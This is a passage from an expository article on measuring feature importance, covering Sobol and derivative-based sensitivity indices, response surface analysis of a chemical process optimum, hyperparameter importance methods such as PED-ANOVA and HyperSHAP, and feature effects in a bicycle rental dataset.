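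Morris scores and Sobol indices measure different things, so they need not rank features in the same order. In the table, x3 has a slightly larger mean absolute slope than x1, but its first-order index is zero. *Ishigami Function*, a page of the gsa-module software documentation, reports that two ways of choosing the points gave significantly different Morris scores. It prefers the one whose ranking matches the first-order indices, on the mistaken grounds that both measures capture the same information.

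Derivative-based global measures replace Morris's finite steps with true slopes, at points from the whole range instead of a grid. The most common one is the mean squared slope, ν. Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko proved that it limits the total index. For a feature that varies evenly between a and b, with V the variance of the output,

total index ≤ ((b − a)²/π²)·ν/V

A function cannot vary much across a range without being steep somewhere, so a small mean squared slope guarantees a small total index. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues extended this bound to a much broader class of distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012).

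A function can have a large mean squared slope and still vary very little. For example, 0.01·sin(1000·x) has slopes as large as 10 but never moves more than 0.01 from zero. On the Ishigami function, the upper limits that the mean squared slopes place on the total indices are 2.2 for x1, 7.1 for x2 and 3.2 for x3, which are useless because no index can exceed 1. The limit is much tighter where the output is linear in the feature, exceeding the true total index by only about 22%.

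The measure is therefore good for finding features to discard but unreliable for ranking the rest. Kucherenko and Iooss likewise warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear models. The measure's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Reverse-mode differentiation can find the slopes for all features at one point with at most four to six times the computation of a single run, however many features there are.

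### Varying one feature at a time

In a simpler method that is still common, the analyst sets every feature to a central value, then moves one at a time to its highest and lowest values, returning it to the centre before moving the next. The sensitivity to each feature is the difference between its two outputs divided by the distance between its two values. On the Ishigami function this takes seven runs, including one at the centre, and all seven outputs are 0, so every feature gets a sensitivity of 0.

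This is partly bad luck, because the sine is zero at −π, 0 and π. An analyst who traced each feature through its whole range would find the curves for x1 and x2, but the curve for x3 would still be flat because x1 stays at 0. The sum of the three curves has a variance of 6.6, less than half the true figure.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one feature at a time from a central point. If the possible inputs form a cube with sides of length 1, moving one feature by 1/2 from the centre reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. All the points reachable this way lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. The analyst covers even less than this, because the points tested lie on only a few lines inside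 the sphere.

The geometry shows how much of the input space the analyst has not seen, but not that the conclusions are wrong. If a model is additive, tracing each feature's curve through a single point determines the whole function. In their 2019 review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis only for linear models. That restriction is right if the analyst measures only a slope or a pair of endpoints for each feature, but too strict if the analyst traces complete curves. The more serious problem is that an analyst who has only moved one feature at a time has no evidence that the model is additive.

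The review examined papers from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. The reviewers took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas and kept 280 papers. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, 41% used global analysis, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear, and 61% were clearly nonlinear.

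The 2017 preprint *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* identified 57 papers, 20% of the 280 reviewed, that wrongly moved one feature at a time in a nonlinear model. Another 125 papers did not make clear which method they used or whether the model was linear. Excluding these raises the flawed share to 37%, and counting them all as flawed raises it to 65%. The 65% figure treats poor reporting as a wrong method, so 20% is the safest of the three. Conference slides by Saltelli (2016) give a much bleaker estimate of only 4 global analyses in every 100 papers. That figure came from a keyword search and is probably too low, according to the later review, because the search misses simple global methods such as scatterplots.

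Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. When only one feature changes, any change in the output must come from it, which makes the result easy to explain. Changing many features at once makes a model more likely to crash, although this also helps modellers find errors. A global analysis may also reveal an inconveniently wide range of outcomes, such as a project that could make a large profit or a large loss.

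### The range decides the ranking

The slope at a point is still a good measure of small changes around that point. Venton and Wright describe the standard method for calculating uncertainty in metrology, the study of measurement. It applies the variance formula for a plane, using the slopes at the estimated values of the inputs. If the inputs are uncertain by only a tiny amount, the shape of the surface further away doesn't affect the result.

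The Ishigami function shows how local and global measures of importance are related. *AVaN Pack* (2019), which presents software for this kind of calculation, uses the function with each feature between −π/10 and π/10. On that range, x1 alone contributes a variance of 0.032 and x2 contributes 0.040. The table compares the total indices on this range with those on a narrower range and a wider one.

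| Range of each feature | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| −π/10 to π/10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| −π to π | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The leading feature changes twice as the range widens, and x3 matters only on the widest range. On a range from −0.01 to 0.01, x1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, as the gradient (1, 0, 0) suggests. The slope at the origin therefore shows which features matter to an operator who keeps all three very close to zero, but not to a designer who must allow for the full range.

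A global index is therefore global only over the range of inputs someone has chosen. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019), which first tests its method on the Ishigami function, suggests that a more complete analysis would compare several ranges. The choice of range can also be self-serving. Saltelli and colleagues report that in regulatory disputes, companies tend to inflate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to understate it. An analyst may also have good reasons to limit the inputs. For example, someone tuning a neural network may calculate variance shares only among the configurations that perform well.

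The calculations above also assume that the features are independent. If x3 always had the same value as x1, anyone who knew x3 would also know x1, so the first-order index of x3 would rise from zero to equal that of x1, even though the formula for f stayed the same. Razavi and colleagues observe that nearly all applications assume uncorrelated inputs, and that ignoring real correlations can bias or even falsify the results. Statisticians have extended the variance decomposition to correlated features, and some newer methods use game theory to divide the variance that these features share.

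## A chemical process at its best setting: importance where every slope is zero

Two of the three slopes are zero at the centre of the Ishigami function, but at the best setting of a chemical process usually all of them are, because the response peaks there. The statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson (1951) presented a method for finding such settings by experiment in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, recall that the British chemical company ICI had tried and failed to plan large experiments entirely in advance. Results often came back within days or hours, so it made more sense to run small experiments and use each one to plan the next. This approach became known as response surface methodology.

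### Climbing the hill

Maghsoodloo works through a standard example in lecture notes on a textbook by Douglas Montgomery. Engineers want to maximize the yield of a reaction, and they control two features, or factors: reaction time and temperature. The process currently runs for 35 minutes at 155 °F. The engineers test it five times at this setting and once at each corner of a square around it, 5 minutes and 5 °F to either side. Let x1 and x2 count steps of 5 minutes and 5 °F from the centre. The best-fitting plane is

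yield = 40.44 + 0.775·x1 + 0.325·x2

The method of steepest ascent changes the factors in proportion to their slopes, so the engineers add 2.1 °F for every 5 minutes. They test points along this path until the yield stops rising, then run a new experiment around the best point, at 85 minutes and 175 °F. The first plane predicts a yield of 49.5% there, but the actual yield is about 80%, so the slopes at the starting point greatly understate the increase.

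Near the top, a plane no longer fits, so the model needs squares and a product. Corners and a centre cannot show which factor causes the curvature, because x1² and x2² are both 1 at every corner and both 0 at the centre. The engineers therefore add test points further out along each axis. Box and Wilson introduced this arrangement, the composite design, according to Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*. With x1 and x2 now measured from the new centre, the fitted surface is

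yield = 79.94 + 0.995·x1 + 0.515·x2 − 1.376·x1² − 1.001·x2² + 0.25·x1·x2

For any number of factors, the same kind of surface has the form

y = b0 + x′b + x′Bx

where x lists the factors, b lists the linear coefficients, and B is a symmetric table. The diagonal of B holds the coefficients of the squares, and the other entries are half the coefficients of the products. In the example, the rows of B are (−1.376, 0.125) and (0.125, −1.001). The gradient is b + 2Bx and the Hessian is 2B. The gradient is zero at the stationary point,

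x = −½B⁻¹b

This is (0.389, 0.306) in the example, or 86.9 minutes and 176.5 °F, with a predicted yield of 80.2%.

| Setting | Measure | Time | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 min, 155 °F | Slope | 0.775 | 0.325 |
| 85 min, 175 °F | Slope | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 86.9 min, 176.5 °F | Slope | 0 | 0 |
| 86.9 min, 176.5 °F | Yield lost by moving one unit | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The slopes must be zero at an optimum inside the permitted range, because otherwise a small step in the right direction would raise the yield. Any measure based on the gradient, including the first section's variance formula for a plane, therefore gives both factors an importance of zero. This is nearly right for very small drifts, since a reaction that runs half a minute too long loses only 0.014 percentage points of yield. But one that runs 5 minutes too long loses 1.4 points, a hundred times as much, because the loss grows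 with the square of the drift.

### Reading the curvature

Since the slopes are zero, the differences between the factors at the optimum lie in the curvature. With two factors a contour map shows it, but with four or more the coefficients are hard to interpret. Canonical analysis simplifies them in two steps. The analyst first measures every setting from the stationary point, which removes the linear terms. The analyst then rotates the axes until they line up with the eigenvectors of B, which removes the products. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which the curvature acts separately, and each has an eigenvalue giving its size. In the example the result is

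yield = 80.21 − 1.414·w1² − 0.963·w2²

where w1 and w2 are distances along the new axes. Each eigenvalue is the change in yield per squared unit moved in its direction, so a negative eigenvalue means a loss. One unit along w1 adds 4.8 minutes and removes 1.4 °F, and costs 1.41 points. One unit along w2 adds 1.4 minutes and 4.8 °F, and costs 0.96 points. Two units along w1 cost 5.7 points.

The two directions are close to the time and temperature axes because the interaction is weak. With no interaction, they would match the axes exactly and each eigenvalue would correspond to a single factor, but in general an eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of factors.

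The eigenvalues also depend on the units. If the engineers had measured temperature in steps of 10 °F instead of 5, the eigenvalues would be −1.35 and −4.03, and yield would now fall fastest in the direction that is mostly temperature. The path of steepest ascent from the first setting would also change, from 2.1 °F for every 5 minutes to 8.4 °F. The predicted yield at each setting, the location of the optimum and the signs of the eigenvalues would stay the same.

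*Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm*, a guide to a statistics package, recommends coding the factors so that they all vary over the same range in the experiment. This gives each factor an equal chance to influence the path of steepest ascent, but it also makes the ranking depend on the ranges the experimenter chose. Someone running the plant would more naturally scale each factor by how much it drifts in normal operation. Suppose time varies around the optimum with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and temperature varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 °F. Variation in time then lowers the yield by an average of 1.376 × 0.2², or 0.055 points, and variation in temperature lowers it by an average of 1.00 points. Better temperature control could recover about 95% of the lost yield, even though the curvature in time is larger per coded unit.

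### Ridges and saddles

Interactions matter more when an eigenvalue is near zero. Take the surface

y = 80 − (x1 + x2)²

At (0, 0), raising either factor by one unit lowers the yield by 1 point, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the yield unchanged. The eigenvalues are −2 for moving both factors in the same direction and 0 for moving them in opposite directions. The optimum is a level ridge, and only the sum of the factors affects the yield. The importance of x1 therefore depends on what happens to x2. An error in x1 lowers the yield if x2 stays fixed, but not if an operator can adjust x2 to compensate.

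For any factor at a maximum, the loss per squared unit with the other factors fixed is the factor's diagonal entry in B, without the minus sign. If the other factors are readjusted to their best values, the loss per squared unit is the reciprocal of the factor's diagonal entry in B⁻¹, again without the sign. For time in the yield example, the two losses are 1.38 and 1.36. They are 4.11 and 0.71 for the first factor in a two-factor experiment from the textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, where the eigenvalues are −12.7 and −0.5.

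NIST's *Single response*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, points out that every setting along a ridge gives nearly the best yield, so an engineer can choose among them on other grounds, such as cost.

An eigenvalue near zero also makes the stationary point unreliable, because B⁻¹ contains the reciprocal of each eigenvalue. In an example from the rsm guide, carbon monoxide concentration depends on ethanol content and the air-to-fuel ratio. The eigenvalues are −8.89 and 0.19, and the calculated stationary point is about 15 units from the centre along each axis, although the experiment covered only one unit either way. That point would require a negative amount of ethanol. By default, the software treats the small eigenvalue as zero and reports a point on the ridge near the centre of the experiment.

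If some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, the stationary point is a saddle, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Box and Liu found one while designing a paper helicopter to stay in the air as long as possible. Their four factors were wing area, wing length-to-width ratio, body width and body length. They had expected a maximum, but one of the four eigenvalues was +3.24, with a standard error of about 0.61.

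In the fitted model from the rsm guide, all four squared terms have negative coefficients, so changing any one dimension from the saddle point shortens the predicted flight, although for body length the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. An analyst who changed one factor at a time would mistake the saddle point for a maximum. But the predicted flight is longer for a design with larger wings, a lower length-to-width ratio and a longer, narrower body, and for one with all four changes reversed. Wing area accounts for much of this combined change, even though its slope at the centre of the experiment was only −0.08, with a standard error of 0.64.

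Box and Liu built helicopters along this line in both directions. Flight time rose from about 3.7 seconds near the saddle to more than 4 seconds on each side, then fell again. The fitted quadratic rises without limit in both directions, so it could indicate two better regions but not locate either peak.

### Two peaks with opposite rankings

When a surface has several peaks, each can have its own ranking of the factors. Consider

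f = exp(−4(x1 + 2)² − x2²) + exp(−(x1 − 2)² − 4·x2²)

This surface has two hills of height 1, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), far enough apart that neither noticeably affects the other's peak. The left hill is narrow in x1 and wide in x2, and the right hill is the reverse. Near the left peak the eigenvalues are −4 for x1 and −1 for x2, and near the right peak they are −1 for x1 and −4 for x2.

| Step of 0.5 from the peak | Loss at (−2, 0) | Loss at (2, 0) |
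|---|---|---|
| In x1 | 63% | 22% |
| In x2 | 22% | 63% |

An operator at the left peak should control x1 more tightly than x2, and an operator at the right peak should do the reverse. A global measure can hide this difference. If both factors range from −5 to 5, the mean squared slope is 0.039 for each, so they are equally important by that measure. Engineers tuning neural networks sometimes restrict the calculation to the best-performing settings, but this would not reveal the difference either if settings from both hills were pooled.

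On a surface with several peaks, steepest ascent finds only one, and the starting point determines which. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box describes a game in which one player chooses a strategy for exploring an unknown surface and a devil's advocate then chooses the surface. Against steepest ascent, the devil's advocate picks a surface with many bumps.

### When a limit stops the climb

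The best permitted setting may also lie on a boundary, for instance when a reactor can't run any longer or get any hotter. The slopes need not be zero there. Suppose the reaction in the yield example can last at most 80 minutes. The best temperature is then 175.7 °F, and the yield is 77.6%. The slope in temperature is zero because the engineers can still adjust temperature freely. The slope in time is 0.76 points per minute, which is the rate at which the best yield would start to rise if the limit were relaxed. Economists call this rate a shadow price.

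A shadow price is a local measure. One extra minute would add 0.70 points, slightly less than the slope of 0.76, because the surface flattens towards the top. Removing the limit would let the reaction run about 7 minutes longer. At 0.76 points per minute, this would add 5.3 points, but the true gain is only 2.6.

Close to the limit, a small change in time now changes the yield in proportion to its size, while a small change in temperature changes the yield in proportion to the square of its size. The gradient is therefore a good guide to whether a longer reaction is worth the expense, but not to how precisely to control the temperature.

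The edge of the region covered by the experiment is another kind of boundary, because the fitted surface is unreliable beyond it. Ridge analysis finds the best predicted point at a fixed distance R from the centre. At that point the gradient points directly away from the centre, and its length is the gain per unit of extra distance. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* applies the method to a four-factor chemical process whose stationary point is a saddle. At a distance of 1.4, the edge of the experiment along each axis, the predicted gain is 13.5 points per unit of distance.

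| Distance from centre | Best predicted conversion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 8.3 |
| 1.4 | 55.6 | 9.6 |
| 2.0 | 64.6 | 16.5 |

The standard error grows quickly beyond 1.4, so the larger predicted gains are also less certain. The chapter recommends running more experiments in or near the region already covered before going further.

### How certain are the peak and its curvature?

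The location of a peak can be very uncertain even when the model fits fairly well. The same chapter analyses an experiment of 11 runs in which the fitted surface explains 84% of the variation in the output. The 95% confidence region for the peak covers almost the entire area of the experiment. The region is small for a second set of results from the same test points, where the fit explains 99%. A large region may also mean that the surface is nearly flat around the peak, in which case missing the exact optimum changes the output little.

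Eigenvalues have confidence intervals too. For another process in the chapter, with temperature and concentration as factors, the smaller eigenvalue is −2.67, with a 95% interval from −4.83 to −0.52. The interval excludes zero, so the data support a maximum. But moving one unit in the corresponding direction could lower yield by anywhere from half a point to nearly five, so it is unclear whether an operator can neglect that combination of factors or needs to control it closely.

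The rsm guide analyses a dataset very similar to the one in the time and temperature example. The coefficients of the squared terms are −1.31 for time and −0.93 for temperature, each with a standard error of 0.06, so the larger curvature in time is well established in those units. The coefficient of the product is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.08, and is not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the canonical directions differ from the time and temperature axes.

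NIST recommends a confirmation run at the estimated optimum. In its chemical example, the model predicted a yield of 77.6% and the run gave 76.5%. But a run at the optimum checks only the predicted yield there. To check which factor matters more near the optimum, the engineer also has to move each factor in turn some distance from its best setting and compare the drops in yield.

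## Tuning a neural network: which settings matter overall and which matter among the best

A neural network learns its weights from data, but an engineer has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the number and width of the layers. Choosing them is like searching for the best reaction time and temperature, but with more factors and more ways to fail completely. In this section, the features are the hyperparameters, a configuration is one value for each, and the output is the trained network's accuracy or error rate on new data.

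Most of the variation in this output can come from configurations that nobody would use. *PED-ANOVA* (Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter, 2023) gives an example in which accuracy rises by about 97 points from the worst configuration to the start of the top tenth, and by only 3 points from there to the best. Variance shares over all configurations mostly reflect the settings' effects on the first 97 points, but a designer who already has a decent network wants to know which settings account for the remaining 3.

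Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, applied functional ANOVA, the variance decomposition used on the Ishigami function, to hyperparameters. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict performance from the results of earlier runs, then divided the variance of its predictions among the settings. They averaged over all configurations because they wanted to know how each setting affects performance in general.

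A setting that explains a large share of the variance in performance isn't always worth tuning. As van Rijn and Hutter (2018) point out in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, the same value may work best on most datasets, in which case a good default is enough.

### Clipping poor results, or starting from the best configuration

Hutter and colleagues also suggested a way to concentrate on good configurations. Let f(x) be the error rate of configuration x, and choose a threshold f*, such as the highest error rate in the top tenth. Then replace every worse result with the threshold:

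g(x) = min(f(x), f*)

All poor configurations now count as equally poor, so the differences between them add nothing to the variance of g. The analyst divides this variance among the settings as before.

Watanabe and colleagues object that this calculation still covers the whole space. Their example is the function min(x², 1), with x spread evenly between −L and L. Its variance is 0.089 when L is 1, 0.049 when L is 10 and 0.005 when L is 100, although the good region, from −1 to 1, stays the same.

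Importance is a share of the variance, so a loss of variance leaves the scores unchanged if every setting loses the same proportion, but settings can lose different proportions. Suppose the error is x1² + x2², clipped at 1. The good region is a circle in which the two settings play identical roles, and if both range from −1 to 1, they get equal scores. If the analyst widens only the range of x1, to −10 to 10, its score becomes about 38 times that of x2. The higher score correctly reflects that a random search is now much more likely to get x1 wrong, but nothing inside the good region has changed.

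Biedenkapp, Marben and colleagues (2018), in *CAVE*, vary one setting across its whole range, keep the others at their values in the best configuration found, and calculate the variance of the predicted performance. The setting's local importance is this variance divided by the sum of the variances for all settings. They applied the measure to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The same setting ranked first by both measures, with 62% in functional ANOVA and 93% locally. Another setting had 7.5% in functional ANOVA but only 0.5% locally, and a third had less than 0.01% in functional ANOVA but 3.5% locally.

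Varying one setting at a time from the best point is not a local measure either, according to Watanabe and colleagues, because each setting moves far outside the good region. In their example, x1 and x2 both range from −5 to 5. The error is x1² + x2² where that sum is at least 3, and x1² + x2²/100 inside the circle where it is smaller. Moving each setting across its full range from the best point, (0, 0), gives an error variance of 55.6 for x1 and 60.5 for x2. Within the circle, which contains the best 9% of configurations, x2 hardly matters, and the variances are 0.559 for x1 and 0.059 for x2.

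The measure in *CAVE* still shows how much one badly chosen setting could hurt performance, so the objection is mainly to calling it local. Watanabe and colleagues use "local" only for a variance analysis done entirely within a chosen subset.

Their own figure of 0.059 also needs careful interpretation, because inside the circle x2 can directly change the error by at most 0.03, far too little to produce that variance. Almost all of the variance arises because a configuration with a large x2 must have a small x1 to stay inside the circle, so knowing x2 narrows the range of x1. Selecting configurations by performance makes the settings dependent on each other even if the analyst drew them independently.

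### How PED-ANOVA compares the good with the best

In PED-ANOVA, the analyst sorts the configurations by error and chooses two fractions, γ and a smaller γ′. If γ is 0.1 and γ′ is 0.01, the top-γ set is the best tenth of the configurations and the top-γ′ set is the best hundredth. For each configuration in the top-γ set, the method replaces the error rate with a yes-or-no outcome, which is whether the configuration also belongs to the top-γ′ set. The fraction that do is γ′/γ, or one in ten in this example.

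For each setting, let p(x) be the density of its values in the top-γ set, and p′(x) the density in the top-γ′ set. These are marginal densities, which describe one setting and ignore the others. The analyst estimates them with smoothed histograms. Among the top-γ configurations in which the setting has the value x, the fraction that also reach the top-γ′ set is

(γ′/γ)·p′(x)/p(x)

If the two densities are equal, this fraction is the same for every x, and the setting's value does not help to separate the best from the merely good. The setting's importance is the variance of this fraction across the top-γ set:

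v = (γ′/γ)²·∫ (p′(x)/p(x) − 1)²·p(x) dx

The integral is the Pearson divergence, a measure of how far apart two densities are. For a setting with a few separate values, a sum replaces the integral. Dividing each v by the total for all settings gives percentages. With γ = 1, the score compares the top-γ′ set with all configurations, so it is global.

Take an invented example with two settings, each with two possible values.

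| | Wide network | Data augmentation on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all configurations | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the top tenth | 95% | 60% |
| Share of the top hundredth | 99% | 90% |
| Divergence, all to top tenth | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Divergence, top tenth to top hundredth | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Width matters most for reaching the top tenth of networks. Augmentation matters more for reaching the top hundredth, because nearly all networks in the top tenth are wide and width therefore explains little of the difference between them. A low local score for width doesn't mean the designer can choose a narrow network.

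The calculation is fast because it needs only one-dimensional densities. It takes less than a second for 100,000 configurations, while Watanabe and colleagues estimate that the random-forest method would take more than a week.

Because the outcome is yes-or-no, a configuration that just misses the top hundredth counts the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. This stops the worst failures from dominating the result and lets the analyst include crashed runs. But the percentages don't show how much a setting changes accuracy. Watanabe and colleagues report that accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, has already levelled off by the top tenth. A setting could therefore score highly there for an improvement too small to matter.

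### A test with a known answer

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on an artificial error function with four settings, each between −5 and 5. The error is a weighted sum of the squared settings, with weights that change close to zero.

| Weight | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 from zero | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Less than 1 from zero | 0.008 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Overall, x1 is the most important of the four settings. Near the optimum, where all four are close to zero, it is the least important, behind x2, x3 and x4, in that order.

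Over the whole space, PED-ANOVA and functional ANOVA both ranked x1 first. They differed on x2, which contributed about 20% to reaching the top tenth under PED-ANOVA but only about 3% of the variance under functional ANOVA. This is because the variance depends heavily on the very large errors that x1 causes far from zero.

For the step from the top tenth to the top hundredth, PED-ANOVA found x2 and x3 most important and x1 less so, but x4, not x1, scored close to zero. The reversed order holds only where all four settings are within 1 of zero, which is 0.16% of the space, so most of the top hundredth lies outside that region. The test shows that PED-ANOVA can detect a change in ranking, but the top hundredth was too broad to show the order at the optimum.

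### Image classification: 41 million configurations

For a realistic example, Watanabe and colleagues used JAHS-Bench-201, a benchmark that predicts the accuracy of image classifiers from their settings. They analysed 12 settings on a grid of 41,343,750 configurations. Six settings determine the operations in the network's repeating building block, such as a convolution, an average or no connection. Another turns on TrivialAugment, a data augmentation method that randomly alters the training images. The table gives importance scores in percent for seven of the settings on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs.

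| Setting | Variance of accuracy | All to top tenth | All to top hundredth | Top tenth to top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width multiplier | 1.6 | 60.2 | 35.3 | 9.1 |
| Data augmentation | 0.0 | 4.3 | 13.2 | 28.3 |
| Operation 1 | 11.9 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Operation 3 | 64.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Operation 6 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| Learning rate | 1.4 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Activation function | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

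In ordinary variance analysis, operation 3 is by far the most important setting and data augmentation has no importance. Yet even among the best 1% of networks, the options for operation 3 remain spread fairly evenly, so the variance it explains must come mainly from differences among poorer networks. This could happen if one option often makes a network fail, but networks that avoid failure do about equally well with any option. The exact figure of 65% is uncertain because the random-forest method was too slow to run on more than 10,000 configurations at a time, and its estimates had not settled at that sample size.

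Width matters most for reaching the top tenth of configurations, with a score of 60%, but its score for getting from there to the top hundredth is only 9%. The width multiplier is nearly always 16 in both groups, so width does little to distinguish them. Augmentation's score rises from 4% to 28% because only the top hundredth strongly favours turning it on.

Clipping only partly corrects the ordinary ranking. When Watanabe and colleagues clipped the results at the threshold for the top 1%, operation 3's share of the importance fell to 1.7%, but width still had 72% and augmentation only 8%. Width scores high after clipping because it separates good networks from bad ones, even though it varies little among the good ones.

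The preferred width of 16 is the largest of the three tested (4, 8 and 16), so the best value lies on a boundary, as it did with the time limit on the chemical reaction. If wider networks are more accurate, adding a width of 32 could make width important among the best configurations again. The 9% therefore shows that width matters little among the best configurations on this grid, but accuracy may still improve beyond a width of 16.

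The importance of width falls much less on the benchmark's other two datasets, from 41% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST and from 45% to 30% on a set of tissue images. Width remains the highest-scoring setting on both, so the scores do not support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that it no longer needs tuning there. They give sounder advice on removing settings from a search, which is to fix a setting at its default only if both its global and local scores are low, as with the activation function on CIFAR-10.

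All these accuracies are predictions from a surrogate, a model fitted to the results of real training runs. The best networks differ little in accuracy, so even small errors in the surrogate could change which configurations rank in the top 1%.

### Dividing the gain from tuning

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, measure importance by the improvement that tuning can achieve over a default configuration. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players. Here the players are settings, and the value of a group of settings is the best performance possible when the engineer tunes only that group and leaves the rest at their defaults. Each setting's share is the average amount it adds to this value over all the orders in which the settings could join the group.

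Suppose one setting has two possible values, another has ten, and each adds one point to performance only at its best value. If every value is equally likely, the settings contribute variances of 0.25 and 0.09 to performance, so the first appears nearly three times as important. If both settings default to poor values, each has a Shapley score of 1, the gain available from tuning it. If both default to their best values, both Shapley scores are 0, but the variances stay the same. Unlike PED-ANOVA, the Shapley scores keep the scale of the improvement, but they depend on the default.

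Wever and colleagues also show that a setting's importance in one tuned configuration can differ from its importance across all the configurations tuning could have reached. In one tuned language model, they attributed most of the improvement over the default to the learning rate. Across all reachable configurations, the learning rate and momentum, another setting of the training algorithm, were equally important. Tuning either one would have given a similar gain, and the hyperparameter optimizer happened to change the learning rate.

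As a practical test, they tuned only the two settings that each method ranked highest. The searches guided by Shapley scores reached better performance than those guided by functional ANOVA. This result is better evidence for deciding what to tune than agreement with intuition, but the scores require a separate optimization for every group of settings, which analysts usually run on a surrogate too. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also applies Shapley values to surrogate models of performance. The older measures remain in use, and the analysis tool *DeepCAVE* (2025) offers both functional ANOVA and the local measure from *CAVE*.

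### The shape of the surface near the optimum

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, used real training runs instead of a surrogate. They trained 1,024 configurations of each of three models: a small Llama language model, the text classifier DeBERTaV3 and the image classifier ResNet18. The results for the best 34% to 57% of configurations, depending on the model, matched a quadratic surface plus random noise.

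They inferred this from the distribution of the scores. Without noise, if a quadratic surface curves in k directions, the share of configurations whose error is within e of the best is proportional to e^(k/2). Fitting the distribution therefore estimates k, the effective number of hyperparameters, which is smaller than the number the engineer can adjust, but it does not identify which settings matter.

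PED-ANOVA can't do so either if the surface is quadratic and curves in every direction. Take the error x1² + x2²/100. The configurations below any small error form an ellipse that is ten times as long in x2 as in x1. Moving from the top tenth of such an ellipse to its top hundredth narrows both settings' densities by the same factor, so each setting scores 50%, although a unit step from the optimum in x1 raises the error 100 times as much as one in x2. The same happens around any quadratic peak if the top-γ set fits inside the permitted ranges. For the chemical process, time and temperature would score equally, despite their different curvatures. PED-ANOVA measures each setting relative to how much it already varies among good configurations, so the differences on CIFAR-10 must come from other features of the surface, such as on-off settings and best values at the edge of the grid.

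Noise between training runs limits how small the top fraction can usefully be. When Lourie and colleagues retrained ResNet18 configurations 128 times each, the error rates of the better ones had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points across runs. If configurations differ by less than this, which of them enter the top set depends partly on luck.

### Interactions and the choice of fraction

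The scores in the CIFAR-10 table are first-order, so they can miss settings that matter only in combination. Suppose that, on a plot of two settings, the top tenth of configurations fills a square evenly, while the top hundredth lies along its diagonal. Each setting on its own has the same density in both sets, so both score zero, even though the two must be equal for a configuration to reach the top hundredth. The formula extends to pairs and larger groups, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the group. Wever and colleagues found that interactions of up to three settings explained most of the performance differences in their benchmarks.

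Interactions cause a different problem when one setting determines whether another is used at all. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, give an example with a switch, c. When c is below 0.5, the error is x, which lies between −5 and −2. Otherwise it is y, which lies between 2 and 5. With all configurations as the starting set, the most important setting depends on the target:

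- For reaching the top half, it is c, because every configuration that uses x beats every one that uses y.
- For reaching the top tenth, it is x, because a configuration must also have a low value of x.
- For avoiding the worst tenth, it is y.

The original PED-ANOVA wrongly attributes the effect of the switch to x and y. Near the median, it even scores c below both. Baba and colleagues correct this by comparing a setting's values only among configurations that use it in the same way, so a switched-off setting scores zero. The correction matters because Optuna, a widely used tuning tool, includes the original method, and engineers often choose between several types of model, each with its own settings.

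## Bicycle rentals: an average curve that hides two kinds of day

A yes-or-no feature also changes the effects of other features in a widely used dataset on bicycle rentals. The dataset covers 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012. For each hour, it records the number of bikes rented from the Capital Bikeshare system, the weather, the season and whether it was a working day. Analysts train a model to predict the number of rentals, then examine how the prediction depends on the hour of the day.

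On working days, predicted rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes. On weekends and holidays, they rise to a single broad peak around midday. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents a model with a separate curve for each kind of day. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. About two days in three are working days, so the average effect at 8 am is roughly +130, which is wrong by more than 100 rentals for both kinds of day. Between 8 and 10 am, the two curves move in opposite directions, with the prediction falling by 353 on a working day and rising by 134 on a day off.

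The simplest example of this problem is f = s·x, where s is 1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half, regardless of x. Each case's output is a straight line in x with a slope of 1 or −1, but these lines average to zero at every x.

### Individual curves and two kinds of average

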